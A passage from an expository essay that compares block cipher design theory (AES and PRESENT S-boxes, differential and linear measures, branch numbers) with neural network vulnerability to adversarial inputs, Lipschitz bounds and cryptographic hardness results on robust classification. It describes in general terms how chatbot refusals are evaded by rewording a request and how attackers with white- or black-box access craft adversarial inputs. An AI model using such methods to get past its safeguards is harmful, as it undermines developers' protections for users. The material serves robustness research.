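# Cipher design theory and the resistance of AI safety behaviour to adversarial inputs

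## Ciphers, neural networks and adversarial inputs

A block cipher is a function that scrambles a fixed-length block of bits using a secret key, so that anyone with the key can unscramble it. Block ciphers encrypt much of the world's protected web traffic and disk storage. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which a training procedure tunes until the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or answering questions. Although these jobs are unrelated, cryptographers and machine-learning engineers arrived at much the same construction, which repeatedly alternates a linear step that mixes the whole input with a simple nonlinear step applied to each small piece.

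Since 2001 anyone has been free to study the standard block cipher and feed it any input, and nobody has published a practical way to work out the key from its outputs. By contrast, someone who chooses a neural network's inputs can usually make it fail, for example by getting a chatbot to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Cipher designers have exact measures of how well a function resists chosen inputs. This raises the questions of whether those measures explain the weakness of neural networks, and whether AI developers could borrow the design methods behind them.

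### Block ciphers

The usual example of a block cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate ciphers in 1997 and chose a design called Rijndael in 2000. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, and the key selects one of them. A permutation never gives the same output block for two different input blocks, so decryption always works. AES blocks are 128 bits long, and keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits.

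The cipher lays out the block as a four-by-four grid of bytes (groups of eight bits) and puts it through 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length. A round has four steps:

1. A lookup table called the S-box replaces each byte with another. The byte written 53 in hexadecimal becomes ed, for instance.
2. The rows of the grid rotate by zero, one, two and three places.
3. A fixed matrix multiplies each column, so that each new byte in the column depends on all four old ones. (The last round skips this step.)
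4. The cipher adds a round key to the grid, bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. A public procedure expands the main key into all the round keys, including an extra one that goes in before the first round.

The S-box is the only nonlinear step, and the cipher's security depends on it. Without it, any number of rounds would reduce to a single affine map, E(x) = Mx + c, which is one matrix multiplication and one addition. The published standard determines M, and only c depends on the key. An attacker who saw one message x and its encryption could compute c = E(x) + Mx (adding and subtracting are the same for bits) and then decrypt every other block under that key.

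A smaller S-box illustrates the nonlinearity. *Block Cipher Design Principles*, a university textbook chapter, builds a teaching cipher around a four-bit table that sends 0 to 14, 1 to 4, 2 to 13 and 3 to 1. Changing the input from 0 to 1 flips its last bit and changes the output from 1110 to 0100, which flips the first and third bits. Changing the input from 2 to 3 flips the same input bit, but the output changes from 1101 to 0001, which flips the first and second bits. Under an affine map, the same input change would always flip the same output bits. Attackers look for such regularities, and S-box designers try to leave as few as possible.

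The other steps spread any change in the input across the whole block. Suppose an attacker changes one byte of an AES input. After the first round's matrix step, four bytes differ. The second round's row rotation moves those four into different columns, and that round's matrix step makes all sixteen bytes differ. The mathematician Claude Shannon named both jobs in 1949. Confusion obscures how the output depends on the key, and diffusion spreads the influence of each input bit over the whole output. Every modern block cipher descends from Shannon's proposal to alternate the two.

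Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key. The attacker may submit any inputs and choose later ones based on the outputs, which is called an adaptive chosen-plaintext attack. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) write in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that people expect every practically important cipher to protect its key against at least this kind of attack.

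### Neural networks

Carlini and colleagues write a neural network in a form that a cryptographer would recognise:

f = f_{k+1} ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ f_2 ∘ σ ∘ f_1, where f_j(x) = A_j x + b_j.

The formula is read from right to left, so the input goes through a layer f_1, then the function σ, then the next layer, and so on. Each layer is an affine map whose weights are the entries of the matrix A_j and whose biases are the entries of the vector b_j. The activation function σ acts on each number separately. One popular choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one row of a layer together with its activation function. A small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one for each pixel) and 128 neurons in a single middle layer, has about 100,000 weights and biases.

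Like an S-box, the activation function stops the layers from collapsing into one affine map, but ReLU is nonlinear only at zero. Moving its input from 3 to 4 or from 7 to 8 raises the output by 1, while moving it from −4 to −3 leaves the output unchanged. The response to a small change depends only on which side of zero the input lies. So around almost any input to the network there is a region in which no ReLU's input crosses zero, and inside that region the whole network, however deep, is exactly one affine map. ReLU networks are therefore called piecewise linear. Large language models mostly use smoother relatives of ReLU, for which this is only approximately true.

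Training sets a neural network's weights, rather than a designer choosing them. It starts from arbitrary values and a loss function, which scores how wrong the network's outputs are on a large set of examples. Calculus gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

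A language model's input is text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. In the transformer, the standard design, attention layers then move information from one token's position to another's, and other layers do further computation. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand*, a programmer's account of setting such a model's weights manually, describes these steps. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations, which are distinct from the activation function that helps to produce them. Finally, the model scores every possible next token.

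### Adversarial inputs and safeguards

An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses in order to make a model err. In the standard example, researchers put black and white stickers on stop signs, and an image classifier mistook them for speed limit signs, though any driver would still have stopped. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces such attacks on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient method that also worked on neural networks. It uses the same calculus as training, but the attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on each pixel, and nudges the pixels to make the network more wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see.

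Text does not allow invisibly small changes, since two tokens are either identical or different. Adversarial prompts often keep the meaning fixed instead. NIST describes a chatbot that declined a harmful request in plain English, then answered it when the forbidden term appeared in another form. The two prompts meant the same thing, so they should have received the same response.

The chatbot's first response was a refusal, meaning it declined to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They may also add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* explains. The term "safeguard" covers both trained refusals and filters. Many filters are themselves neural networks, so they can have adversarial inputs too. According to the *International AI Safety Report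 2026*, developers increasingly combine these layers and have made progress on robustness, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

An attack's difficulty depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can see everything, including the weights, and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, but attacks can still be practical. For image classifiers, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and inputs crafted on a substitute model often work on the real target too.

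A defence may stop attackers who do not know about it but fail against those who do. Researchers therefore insist on testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. They have repeatedly published defences after weak tests, and stronger attacks have then broken them. Cryptographers have long addressed this problem by publishing a cipher's whole design and keeping only the key secret.

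### How far the resemblance goes

Cryptographers have taken the likeness seriously enough to publish on it. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) describes both objects as alternating layers of global linear operations and local nonlinear ones. The nonlinear parts are public, and the secrets sit in the linear parts. Side by side, the pieces line up like this:

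| | AES | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Values | bits | real numbers |
| Linear step | fixed public matrix | matrix of trained weights |
| Added vector | secret round key | trained biases |
| Nonlinear step | S-box on each byte | ReLU on each number |
| Repetition | 10 to 14 nearly identical rounds | layers with different weights |
| Output | as long as the input, and reversible | often much shorter than the input |

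The match is looser than it looks in the table. In AES the secret enters only as an added vector, whereas a network's owner may be hiding entire matrices. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) mentions more general cipher constructions with secret affine layers, which match networks more closely. It also warns against treating networks and ciphers as identical. In a cipher, a single-bit difference significantly alters the nonlinear behaviour, and designers guarantee that any difference will reach many S-boxes. A ReLU network has no such guarantee, and a small enough change to the input usually leaves every neuron on the same side of zero.

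Carlini and colleagues wanted to recover a network's weights by querying it, and observed that this resembles a chosen-plaintext attack in which the weights are the key. They named three differences between the two problems.

First, attacks on ciphers and attacks on neural networks have different standards of success. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken as soon as anyone can tell its output from random noise. A network's output isn't meant to look random, so an attempt to steal a model succeeds only if it recovers the actual weights.

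Second, a cipher is reversible, while a network typically takes a large input and returns a small output. An image classifier, for example, should label many different photographs "stop sign". A message authentication code, a keyed function that computes a short tag for a long message, might be a closer cryptographic analogue. But its requirements also differ from a classifier's, because a second message with the same tag is a security failure rather than an intended result.

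Carlini and colleagues found that the largest difference in practice is that networks compute with real numbers, or a computer's approximation of them, while ciphers use finite sets of values. A paper abstract in Schneier on Security's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025) even calls a network "a special type of analog computer". A designer can check every input to an eight-bit S-box and every change to that input, since there are only 256 inputs and 255 nonzero changes. Real-valued inputs can't be checked exhaustively because there is always a smaller change to try. The mismatch also causes problems when a cipher is run inside a network, and *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) offers a protection with little overhead.

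There is a further gap for adversarial inputs, arguably wider than these. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' comparison wants the weights, while the attacker with the stickers wants a wrong answer and may already have the weights. If weights correspond to a key, a white-box attacker holds the key, and AES is not designed to resist such an attacker. A cipher's output is also correct whenever it follows the specification, whereas a classifier can follow its weights perfectly and still misclassify a stop sign.

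### Explaining the weakness and repairing it

The measures that cryptographers use to judge ciphers suggest two conflicting explanations for why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Networks are nearly linear over small regions, which is a classic flaw in a cipher, so perhaps they fail because they lack the nonlinearity that a good S-box provides. Reiner Pope, a chip designer who has written about the parallel between ciphers and networks, made the opposite point in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that when a tiny change to an image completely changes its classification, the network is doing what a cipher does all the time. On this view, a vulnerable network is already too much like a cipher, at least in the directions that an attacker cares about.

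Pope traced the contrast to training. Gradient descent needs derivatives that carry useful information, so engineers add components that keep them simple, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Cipher designers want the reverse, because one of the main attacks on ciphers amounts to differentiating them over the bits. Pope also suggested that a network with random weights might make a reasonable cipher. That looks doubtful for ReLU networks, because the weight-recovery method of Carlini and colleagues does not depend on how the weights were chosen.

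Whether cipher-style design could make AI systems harder to attack is a separate question from what makes them vulnerable. A secret key might help to defend a classifier even if nonlinearity had nothing to do with the original weakness. A correct explanation might also offer no usable remedy. A network that scattered similar inputs as thoroughly as AES does could not learn from examples, because what it learned about one photograph would not help it classify the next.

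Neural network design has borrowed from ciphers at least once. Many ciphers use a construction named after the IBM cryptographer Horst Feistel, which takes a pair (x, y) to the pair (x, y + f(x)). Because x is unchanged, anyone who can compute f can subtract f(x) from the second half to recover y, even if f has no inverse. Patel's interview covers RevNets, a 2017 design that builds neural networks this way. Training normally requires storing the activations of every layer, but a reversible network can save memory by recomputing them. The benefit was efficiency, though, not resistance to attack.

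AI developers would most like to borrow assurance from cipher design. *SBN Explorer* (2026), a study of cryptographic circuits, notes that the layered structure of ciphers like AES makes it possible to prove limits on how differences and linear patterns travel through the rounds. Production AI systems have little to match this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that nearly all leading models go through adversarial training, which means training on attacks, while formal verification has seen little use. But the proofs about AES cover only particular families of attack, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try all the keys. AES therefore lacks information-theoretic security, which holds against unlimited computing power and which NIST, in contrasting cryptography with AI, says modern cryptography often relies on. Confidence that AES resists other attacks comes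 from years of failed public attempts to break it, and NIST has committed to re-evaluating the standard every five years.

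## The cipher measures and what they mean for a classifier

The proofs about AES concern two families of attack. XOR, written ⊕, is the bit addition that AES uses for its round keys. In linear cryptanalysis, the attacker looks for an XOR of input bits that agrees with an XOR of output bits noticeably more or less than half the time. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of inputs with a chosen difference and looks for output differences that occur more often than expected by chance. Nonlinearity measures an S-box's resistance to linear cryptanalysis, and differential uniformity measures its resistance to differential cryptanalysis. The strict avalanche criterion and the branch number describe how changes spread.

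PRESENT, a cipher for tiny devices such as radio tags, has an S-box small enough to work through by hand. *PRESENT*, by Bogdanov, Knudsen and colleagues, gives the cipher a 64-bit block and 31 rounds, each of which applies the same four-bit S-box 16 times in parallel. In hexadecimal, where A to F stand for 10 to 15, the S-box's outputs for the inputs 0 to F are, in order, the digits of C56B90AD3EF84712, so 0 becomes C and 1 becomes 5. The input bits below are x3 to x0, with x0 the lowest, and the output bits are y3 to y0.

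### Nonlinearity

An affine function of n bits is the XOR of some of those bits, possibly with a constant 1 added. The nonlinearity of a function f with one output bit is the number of inputs on which f differs from the nearest affine function. Cryptographers compute it with the Walsh transform:

W_f(a) = Σ_x (−1)^(f(x) ⊕ a·x)

Here a is a mask that selects some of the input bits, and a·x is the XOR of the selected bits. An input adds 1 to the sum if f(x) equals a·x, and subtracts 1 otherwise. As Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, explains, W_f(a) is therefore 2^n minus twice the number of disagreements. A value far from zero in either direction means that f is close to a·x or to its complement, which gives

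NL(f) = 2^(n−1) − ½ max_a |W_f(a)|.

The lowest output bit of the PRESENT S-box is y0 = x0 ⊕ x2 ⊕ x3 ⊕ x1x2. Only the product x1x2 keeps it from being affine, and that product equals 1 for four of the 16 inputs. So y0 agrees with x0 ⊕ x2 ⊕ x3 on the other 12, and the Walsh value for that mask is 16 − 2 × 4 = 8. Bogdanov and colleagues required that no Walsh value exceed 8 in size, for any mask and any XOR of output bits. The nonlinearity of y0 is therefore 8 − 4 = 4. The nonlinearity of the whole S-box is the lowest among all the XORs of its output bits, so it is also 4.

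The squares of all the Walsh values of an n-bit Boolean function add up to 2^(2n), so at least one value must have a size of 2^(n/2) or more, which limits nonlinearity to 6 for four bits and 120 for eight. Functions that reach this limit, called bent functions, output 0 and 1 unequally often, whereas each output bit of an invertible S-box must be 0 for exactly half of the inputs. Pommerening (2015) observes in *Cryptanalysis of Bitblock Ciphers* that designers usually give up some nonlinearity to keep this balance and make up for it with more rounds. The AES S-box has a nonlinearity of 112, according to Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Analysis and Comparison of Known and Randomly Generated S-boxes for Block Ciphers*.

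### Differential uniformity

For an input difference a and an output difference b, the difference distribution table records how many inputs turn one into the other:

DDT[a, b] = number of x with S(x) ⊕ S(x ⊕ a) = b

For PRESENT and a = 1, the inputs fall into eight pairs that differ only in the lowest bit, and each output difference comes from two of them:

| Output difference | One pair and its outputs | The other pair and its outputs |
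|---|---|---|
| 3 | C, D → 4, 7 | E, F → 1, 2 |
| 7 | 6, 7 → A, D | A, B → F, 8 |
| 9 | 0, 1 → C, 5 | 4, 5 → 9, 0 |
| D | 2, 3 → 6, B | 8, 9 → 3, E |

Each pair counts twice, because x can be either member. The output differences 3, 7, 9 and D therefore occur for four inputs each, with probability 4/16 = 1/4, and no other difference occurs.

Differential uniformity is the largest entry in the table, excluding the row for a = 0. For PRESENT it is 4. An affine S-box would score 16, since each input difference would determine the output difference. The lowest possible score is 2, because the entries are always even. An invertible six-bit S-box with a score of 2 exists, but Kim describes the eight-bit case as an open problem. The AES S-box scores 4, so an attacker who picks an input difference can predict the output difference with probability at most 4/256, or 2^−6.

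A larger S-box can lower that probability further. *A Compact 16-bit S-box over Tower Field F_(((2^2)^2)^2)^2 with High Security* (Rashidi and Khadem, 2025) reports a differential uniformity of 4 for 16-bit inputs, so the best prediction succeeds with probability 2^−14. But larger S-boxes take more resources to build, and AES gets most of its strength from the way its rounds combine.

### The strict avalanche criterion

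A cipher meets the avalanche criterion if flipping one input bit changes half of the output bits on average. The strict avalanche criterion (SAC) demands more: flipping any one input bit must change each output bit with probability exactly 1/2. The PRESENT S-box fails it. The table gives the probability that each output bit changes:

| Flipped input bit | y3 | y2 | y1 | y0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
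| x0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The first row follows from the pairs above. Because 3, 7, 9 and D are all odd, flipping x0 always flips y0. A cryptanalyst can predict a bit that always flips as easily as one that never flips.

Bogdanov and colleagues also required an S-box in which flipping a single input bit never changes exactly one output bit. They needed this because the linear step in PRESENT only moves bits to new positions, which takes almost no hardware but does no mixing. Without the requirement, a one-bit difference could travel through many rounds without growing.

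Meeting the SAC doesn't make a cipher secure either. *Avalanche Characteristics of Substitution-Permutation Encryption Networks* (Heys and Tavares) cites experiments in which the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US standard before AES, came reasonably close to the SAC after a modest number of rounds. Linear and differential cryptanalysis still worked against all 16 rounds of DES.

### Branch number and the AES bound

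An attacker can encrypt two AES blocks that differ in a chosen way. Adding the same round key to both blocks leaves their difference unchanged, and the linear steps change it in a way the attacker can calculate. The outcome is uncertain only at S-boxes whose inputs differ, which cryptographers call active S-boxes. The attacker hopes that the pair will follow a differential trail, a particular sequence of differences from one round to the next. Multiplying the probabilities at all of a trail's active S-boxes gives an estimate of the trail's probability. A designer can therefore make every trail unlikely by ensuring that each one activates many S-boxes.

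That is the idea behind AES, as its designers explain. Daemen and Rijmen (2001), in *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, measure a linear step λ by its branch number:

B(λ) = min over a ≠ 0 of [w(a) + w(λ(a))]

where w counts the nonzero bytes of a difference. For a step that acts on n bytes, the branch number can be at most n + 1, since a difference in one byte can spread to no more than n. The AES matrix acts on columns of four bytes and has a branch number of 5, as Avanzi (2017), in *A Salad of Block Ciphers*, notes in a survey of cipher design. If one byte of a column differs before the matrix step, all four differ afterwards. If two differ before, at least three differ after. The bit-moving step in PRESENT, counted in groups of four bits, has a branch number of only 2, the least that an invertible linear step can have.

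In AES, any four consecutive rounds have at least 25 active S-boxes. The proof needs only counting:

1. In the second round's matrix step, pick any column that contains a difference. At least five of its bytes differ, counting those that enter the step and those that leave it.
2. The row rotation just before this step gathered the column's bytes from four different columns. The next round's rotation sends them to four different columns again. So at least five columns contain a difference, counting those that leave the first round's matrix step and those that enter the third round's.
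3. Each of those columns also has at least five differing bytes, counted before and after its own matrix step. For the first round's matrix step, these bytes belong to active S-boxes in rounds one and two. For the third round's, they belong to active S-boxes in rounds three and four.
4. That makes at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes.

Each active S-box contributes a probability of at most 2^−6, and a four-round trail has at least 25 of them, so the probability of any such trail is at most (2^−6)^25 = 2^−150. There are only 2^127 pairs of 128-bit blocks with a given difference. An attacker who encrypted all of them would expect at most 2^−23 pairs to follow the trail, which in practice means none.

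The same count works against linear cryptanalysis. The AES S-box has a nonlinearity of 112, so its largest Walsh value is 32 and its largest correlation is 32/256, or 2^−3. With 25 active S-boxes, a four-round linear trail has a correlation of at most 2^−75. According to Daemen and Rijmen, an attack needs a correlation well above 2^−64.

The branch number alone guarantees at least five active S-boxes in every two rounds, and so at least ten in four. With only ten, a trail could have a probability as high as 2^−60, which an attacker could exploit. The row rotation only moves bytes around, but it raises the four-round minimum from ten to 25.

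PRESENT relies on more rounds instead. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that any five rounds have at least ten active S-boxes, each with a probability of at most 2^−2. A 25-round trail therefore has a probability of at most 2^−100, while a 64-bit block allows only 2^63 pairs with a given difference. They also found a five-round trail with exactly ten active S-boxes and a probability of 2^−21, close to the limit of 2^−20.

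### What the bound leaves open

An attacker can use a pair that follows any trail with the right starting and final differences, so the probabilities of all such trails add up. Daemen and Rijmen therefore call limiting the probability of individual trails a sound strategy that "doesn't result in a proof of security", and they list the clustering of trails as an open problem.

The figure of 2^−150 is also an average over keys. With a fixed key, a whole number of the 2^127 pairs follows a trail, so the trail's probability is a multiple of 2^−127. Daemen and Rijmen (2007), in *Plateau Characteristics*, conclude that one can't treat the average as typical. For nearly every key, a given four-round trail never occurs, and for a few keys it is far more likely than 2^−150. They found a similar effect over two rounds of AES. The highest average probability of any two-round trail is 4/2^32, but for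 most keys some trail reaches 32/2^32.

Other attacks don't use trails of this kind. Daemen and Rijmen's *AES and the Wide Trail Design Strategy* describes saturation attacks, which exploit the way AES handles data in whole bytes and can break versions with six or seven rounds. Mouha's 2021 NIST report, *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, lists an attack that recovers part of the key from five-round AES with about three million (2^21.5) encryptions. Five rounds have at least as many active S-boxes as four, so the 2^−150 bound holds for this broken version too.

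Pommerening says in *Bitblock Ciphers* that the known measures give necessary but not sufficient conditions for security, so they can rule a cipher out but can't show that it is secure. He adds that one can compute them efficiently only for blocks of about eight bits. Because of these limits, designers usually measure a small S-box exactly, prove something about how the rounds combine, and add spare rounds.

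### What a classifier needs

A classifier that reads 101 bits and answers yes or no has only two possible output differences, since the verdict either stays the same or changes. For a given input change, let p be the share of inputs whose verdict changes. A cipher designer wants p to be 1/2, because then both outcomes are equally likely, but a classifier is robust only if p is close to 0 for every small change.

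In a robust classifier's difference distribution table, every row for a small input change has almost all inputs under output difference 0. By cipher standards, that is close to the worst possible differential uniformity. The conflict between cipher design and robustness applies only to small changes, since photographs of a stop sign and a speed limit sign differ greatly and should get different labels.

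One can put a number on this with average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. Four functions of 101 bits show the range:

- Parity is the XOR of all the bits. Every flip changes it, so its average sensitivity is 101.
- The XOR of neighbouring products, x1x2 ⊕ x2x3 ⊕ … ⊕ x100x101, meets the SAC. Flipping x50, for example, changes the output exactly when x49 and x51 differ, which is true of half the inputs. With p = 1/2 for each of the 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 50.5.
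- Majority outputs whichever value most of the bits have. A flip matters only if the other 100 bits split evenly, which has a probability of C(100, 50)/2^100, or about 0.08. Its average sensitivity is therefore about 8.
- A function that copies the first bit and ignores the rest has an average sensitivity of 1.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Share of inputs that differ from the nearest affine function | Share of inputs whose output one well-chosen flip can change |
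|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 0 | all |
| Neighbouring products | 50.5 | just under 50% | all but two inputs |
| Majority | about 8 | 46% | 16% |
| First bit only | 1 | 0 | all |

Parity would make a bad classifier because it is as fragile as possible, and a bad cipher component because it is completely predictable. Robustness and cipher strength are therefore not simply opposite ends of one scale, since a cipher needs p near 1/2 and a classifier needs it near 0.

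Making a function more nonlinear doesn't by itself make it more robust. Parity is affine and maximally fragile, while majority is far from every affine function and fairly stable. The third column therefore counts against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they lack an S-box's nonlinearity.

Very high nonlinearity does rule robustness out, though. The Walsh transform gives the average sensitivity directly:

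AS(f) = Σ_a |a| · (W_f(a)/2^n)²

where |a| is the number of bits that the mask a selects. The squared terms add up to 1, so the formula is a weighted average of mask sizes. Thornton works out the squared Walsh values of majority on five bits. They are 144 for the five one-bit masks and for the full mask, 16 for the ten three-bit masks, and 0 for the rest. The formula gives (5 × 1 × 144 + 10 × 3 × 16 + 5 × 144)/1024 = 1.875. A direct count agrees, because each of the five bits matters when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 cases out of 16.

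For a function to be stable, most of the weight must be on small masks. High nonlinearity means that no mask has a large weight, and there are too few small masks to hold most of the total. With 101 bits, if no mask has more than twice the average weight, the average sensitivity is at least 46, compared with 50.5 for a function that meets the SAC. So a function with close to the maximum nonlinearity is nearly as fragile as one that meets the SAC.

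Low average sensitivity doesn't make a function robust against an attacker, who can choose which bits to flip. The function that copies the first bit has the lowest average in the table, yet flipping that bit always changes its output. Majority does better, but ten well-chosen flips still change its output on about 95% of random inputs, whereas ten random flips do so about a fifth of the time. Inputs further from a tie are safer. If 75 of the 101 bits are 1, the attacker needs 25 flips.

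### Bits and real numbers

These examples count flipped bits, which is often the wrong way to measure a change to an image. When a pixel's brightness goes from 127 to 128, all eight bits flip, although nobody could see the difference. Pommerening warns in notes on cryptanalysis that an attack always relates to some algebraic structure, and that a map that looks complex in one structure can look simple in another.

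Ordinary addition, for example, is affine in normal arithmetic, but carrying makes it nonlinear over bits. Thornton analyses the carry out from adding two two-bit numbers. Its largest Walsh value is 8, so its nonlinearity is 4, the same as the PRESENT S-box's. The claim that a ReLU network is nearly linear over small regions is therefore about real numbers, while the claim that AES without its S-box would be affine is about bits. A cipher designer's reasons for avoiding linearity over bits don't apply to linearity over real numbers. We need experiments to find out whether local linearity causes adversarial inputs, or how sensitive the functions that transformers learn are.

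### Lipschitz bounds

For real numbers, the nearest counterpart to the AES bound uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix A, this factor is ‖A‖, the matrix's largest singular value, if one measures changes by their ordinary (Euclidean) length. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its factor is at most 1. For a network with layer matrices A_1 to A_k that outputs a single score s(x), multiplying the factors gives

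|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, where L = ‖A_k‖ × … × ‖A_1‖.

Suppose the classifier answers yes when the score is above zero. If an input has a positive score m, no change to the input shorter than m/L can turn the answer into a no. This holds for that input against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The AES bound covers much less than the Lipschitz bound, because it is an average over inputs and keys, concerns one trail at a time, and doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. But it improves quickly with depth, because every active S-box multiplies the trail's probability by 2^−6 or less. The Lipschitz bound gets worse with depth whenever the layers' factors are above 1. With ten layers, each with a factor of 2, L is 1,024, and a score of 1 is safe only against changes shorter than about 0.001. If pixels take 256 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change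 to one pixel is about 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

A network's true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than the product of its layers' constants. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return any positive input unchanged. Multiplying the constants treats every layer as if it stretches a change in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. For AES, a theorem about how the steps combine raises the count of active S-boxes from ten to 25, but multiplying Lipschitz constants uses no information about how the layers combine.

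Even a good Lipschitz bound protects only against changes that are small in the chosen measure. Stickers on a stop sign change some pixels a lot, and a reworded prompt may share few tokens with the original.

A branch number is a lower bound on how widely a difference spreads, while a Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how large it can become.

### Could a stable classifier mix its inputs internally?

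A good reply to the claim that the two design goals conflict is that only the map from input to verdict has to be stable. The computation in between could mix the input as thoroughly as a cipher designer likes.

With real numbers, it is possible to mix coordinates without reducing stability. Take a scaled Hadamard matrix, such as a four-by-four matrix whose entries are all ½ or −½ and whose rows are at right angles to each other. It turns a change of 1 in one coordinate into a change of size ½ in each of the four, and the length of the change is still 1. Bits can't be mixed this way, since a bit can't change by half, but Avanzi notes that the ciphers Anubis and Khazad use finite-field versions of these matrices for diffusion. This kind of mixing hides little from someone who knows the weights, because they can undo it by multiplying by the inverse matrix.

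Full cipher-strength mixing is possible too. Let g be a robust classifier and E a block cipher with a fixed key, and define

f(x) = g(E⁻¹(E(x))).

The first stage computes E(x), which changes unrecognisably when one input bit flips. The second stage decrypts E(x) and applies g, so the verdict is always g(x) and f is exactly as robust as g. The reply is therefore correct that a classifier can have both internal mixing and a stable verdict.

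The decryption is essential, however, because no simple final step could read a stable verdict directly from the mixed values. If some XOR of the bits of E(x) gave the majority of 101 input bits, it would agree with the first input bit on 54% of inputs, a correlation of 0.08. The number of messages needed for a linear attack is roughly one divided by the square of the correlation, or about 160 here. For comparison, Bogdanov and colleagues estimate that a linear attack on PRESENT would need about 2^84 messages, more than there are possible blocks. A cipher with such an XOR would therefore be far too weak to be secure. The network would also have to undo the mixing before it could do useful work on the content.

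How much this construction hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker can reach:

- An attacker who only sends inputs and reads verdicts gains or loses nothing, because f and g are the same function. Every adversarial input for g also works on f.
- An attacker who has the weights and computes gradients will find that they are useless, since E works on bits and small changes to a real number usually leave its bits alone. But the adversarial inputs are still there, so this is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients without removing the weakness. Someone who knows the design can delete E and E⁻¹ and attack g directly.
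- An attacker who can see or alter the mixed values but doesn't have the key is in real difficulty. This could be someone who intercepts data between two machines that each run half of the model. Flipping a bit of E(x) makes the second machine decrypt an unrelated input, so the attacker can spoil the verdict but can't easily steer it. However, this is just ordinary encryption of data in transit, and both machines must keep the key secret.
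- Someone who downloads the whole model and edits its internal activations has the key along with everything else, and can make the edits after the decryption step.

So internal mixing helps only against attackers who lack access to part of the system, and it does nothing about the inputs they choose. To hinder attackers who choose inputs, the key would have to affect the classifier's verdict. Models with different keys would need to agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on adversarial ones, so that an attacker without the key couldn't tell which changes to an input would work.

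## Theorems linking cryptographic hardness to robustness

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that no adversarial input exists within some distance of a given input. Cryptographers often accept that bad inputs exist, as long as nobody can feasibly find them. For example, a hash function such as SHA-256 turns a message of any length into 256 bits, so some pairs of messages must have the same output, which is called a collision. Hashing about 2^128 random messages would probably find one, but nobody has the computing power to do that, and nobody has found a faster way.

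A classifier could be secure in the same sense if adversarial inputs existed but finding them took more computing than any attacker has. This property is called computational robustness. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, remark that adversarial inputs would not be a problem if they were too hard to find.

Computational hardness can also hurt the defender, because training a robust classifier may itself be computationally infeasible. The theorems below cover both cases. In most of them, an algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, so they describe how difficulty grows but not how much computation a particular system would require.

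### When a robust classifier is too hard to learn

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet thought of the right algorithm. They built a task for which computation is the obstacle, but only for a restricted type of learning algorithm.

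*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) then removed that restriction by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. The paper's classification task is to distinguish random strings from the outputs of a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random.

A robust classifier for this task exists because the generator's outputs are sparse. With 100-bit seeds and 200-bit outputs, there are at most 2^100 outputs among 2^200 strings, and more than 99% of all strings are over 20 bit flips away from every output. A classifier that answers "generated" whenever a string is within ten flips of an output is therefore right more than 99% of the time, even if an attacker flips any ten bits. But it has to compare the string with up to 2^100 outputs, and if the generator is secure,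 no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing. So a robust classifier can exist even when no efficient one does, a possibility missing from the list of four explanations.

Bubeck and colleagues used a generator with a trapdoor to get a classifier that is also fast. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator works with a number N that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise its outputs efficiently, but under the quadratic residuosity assumption, someone who knows only N can't. This assumption is roughly that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo N without knowing the primes. A learner is given examples but not the primes, so it can't find the classifier.

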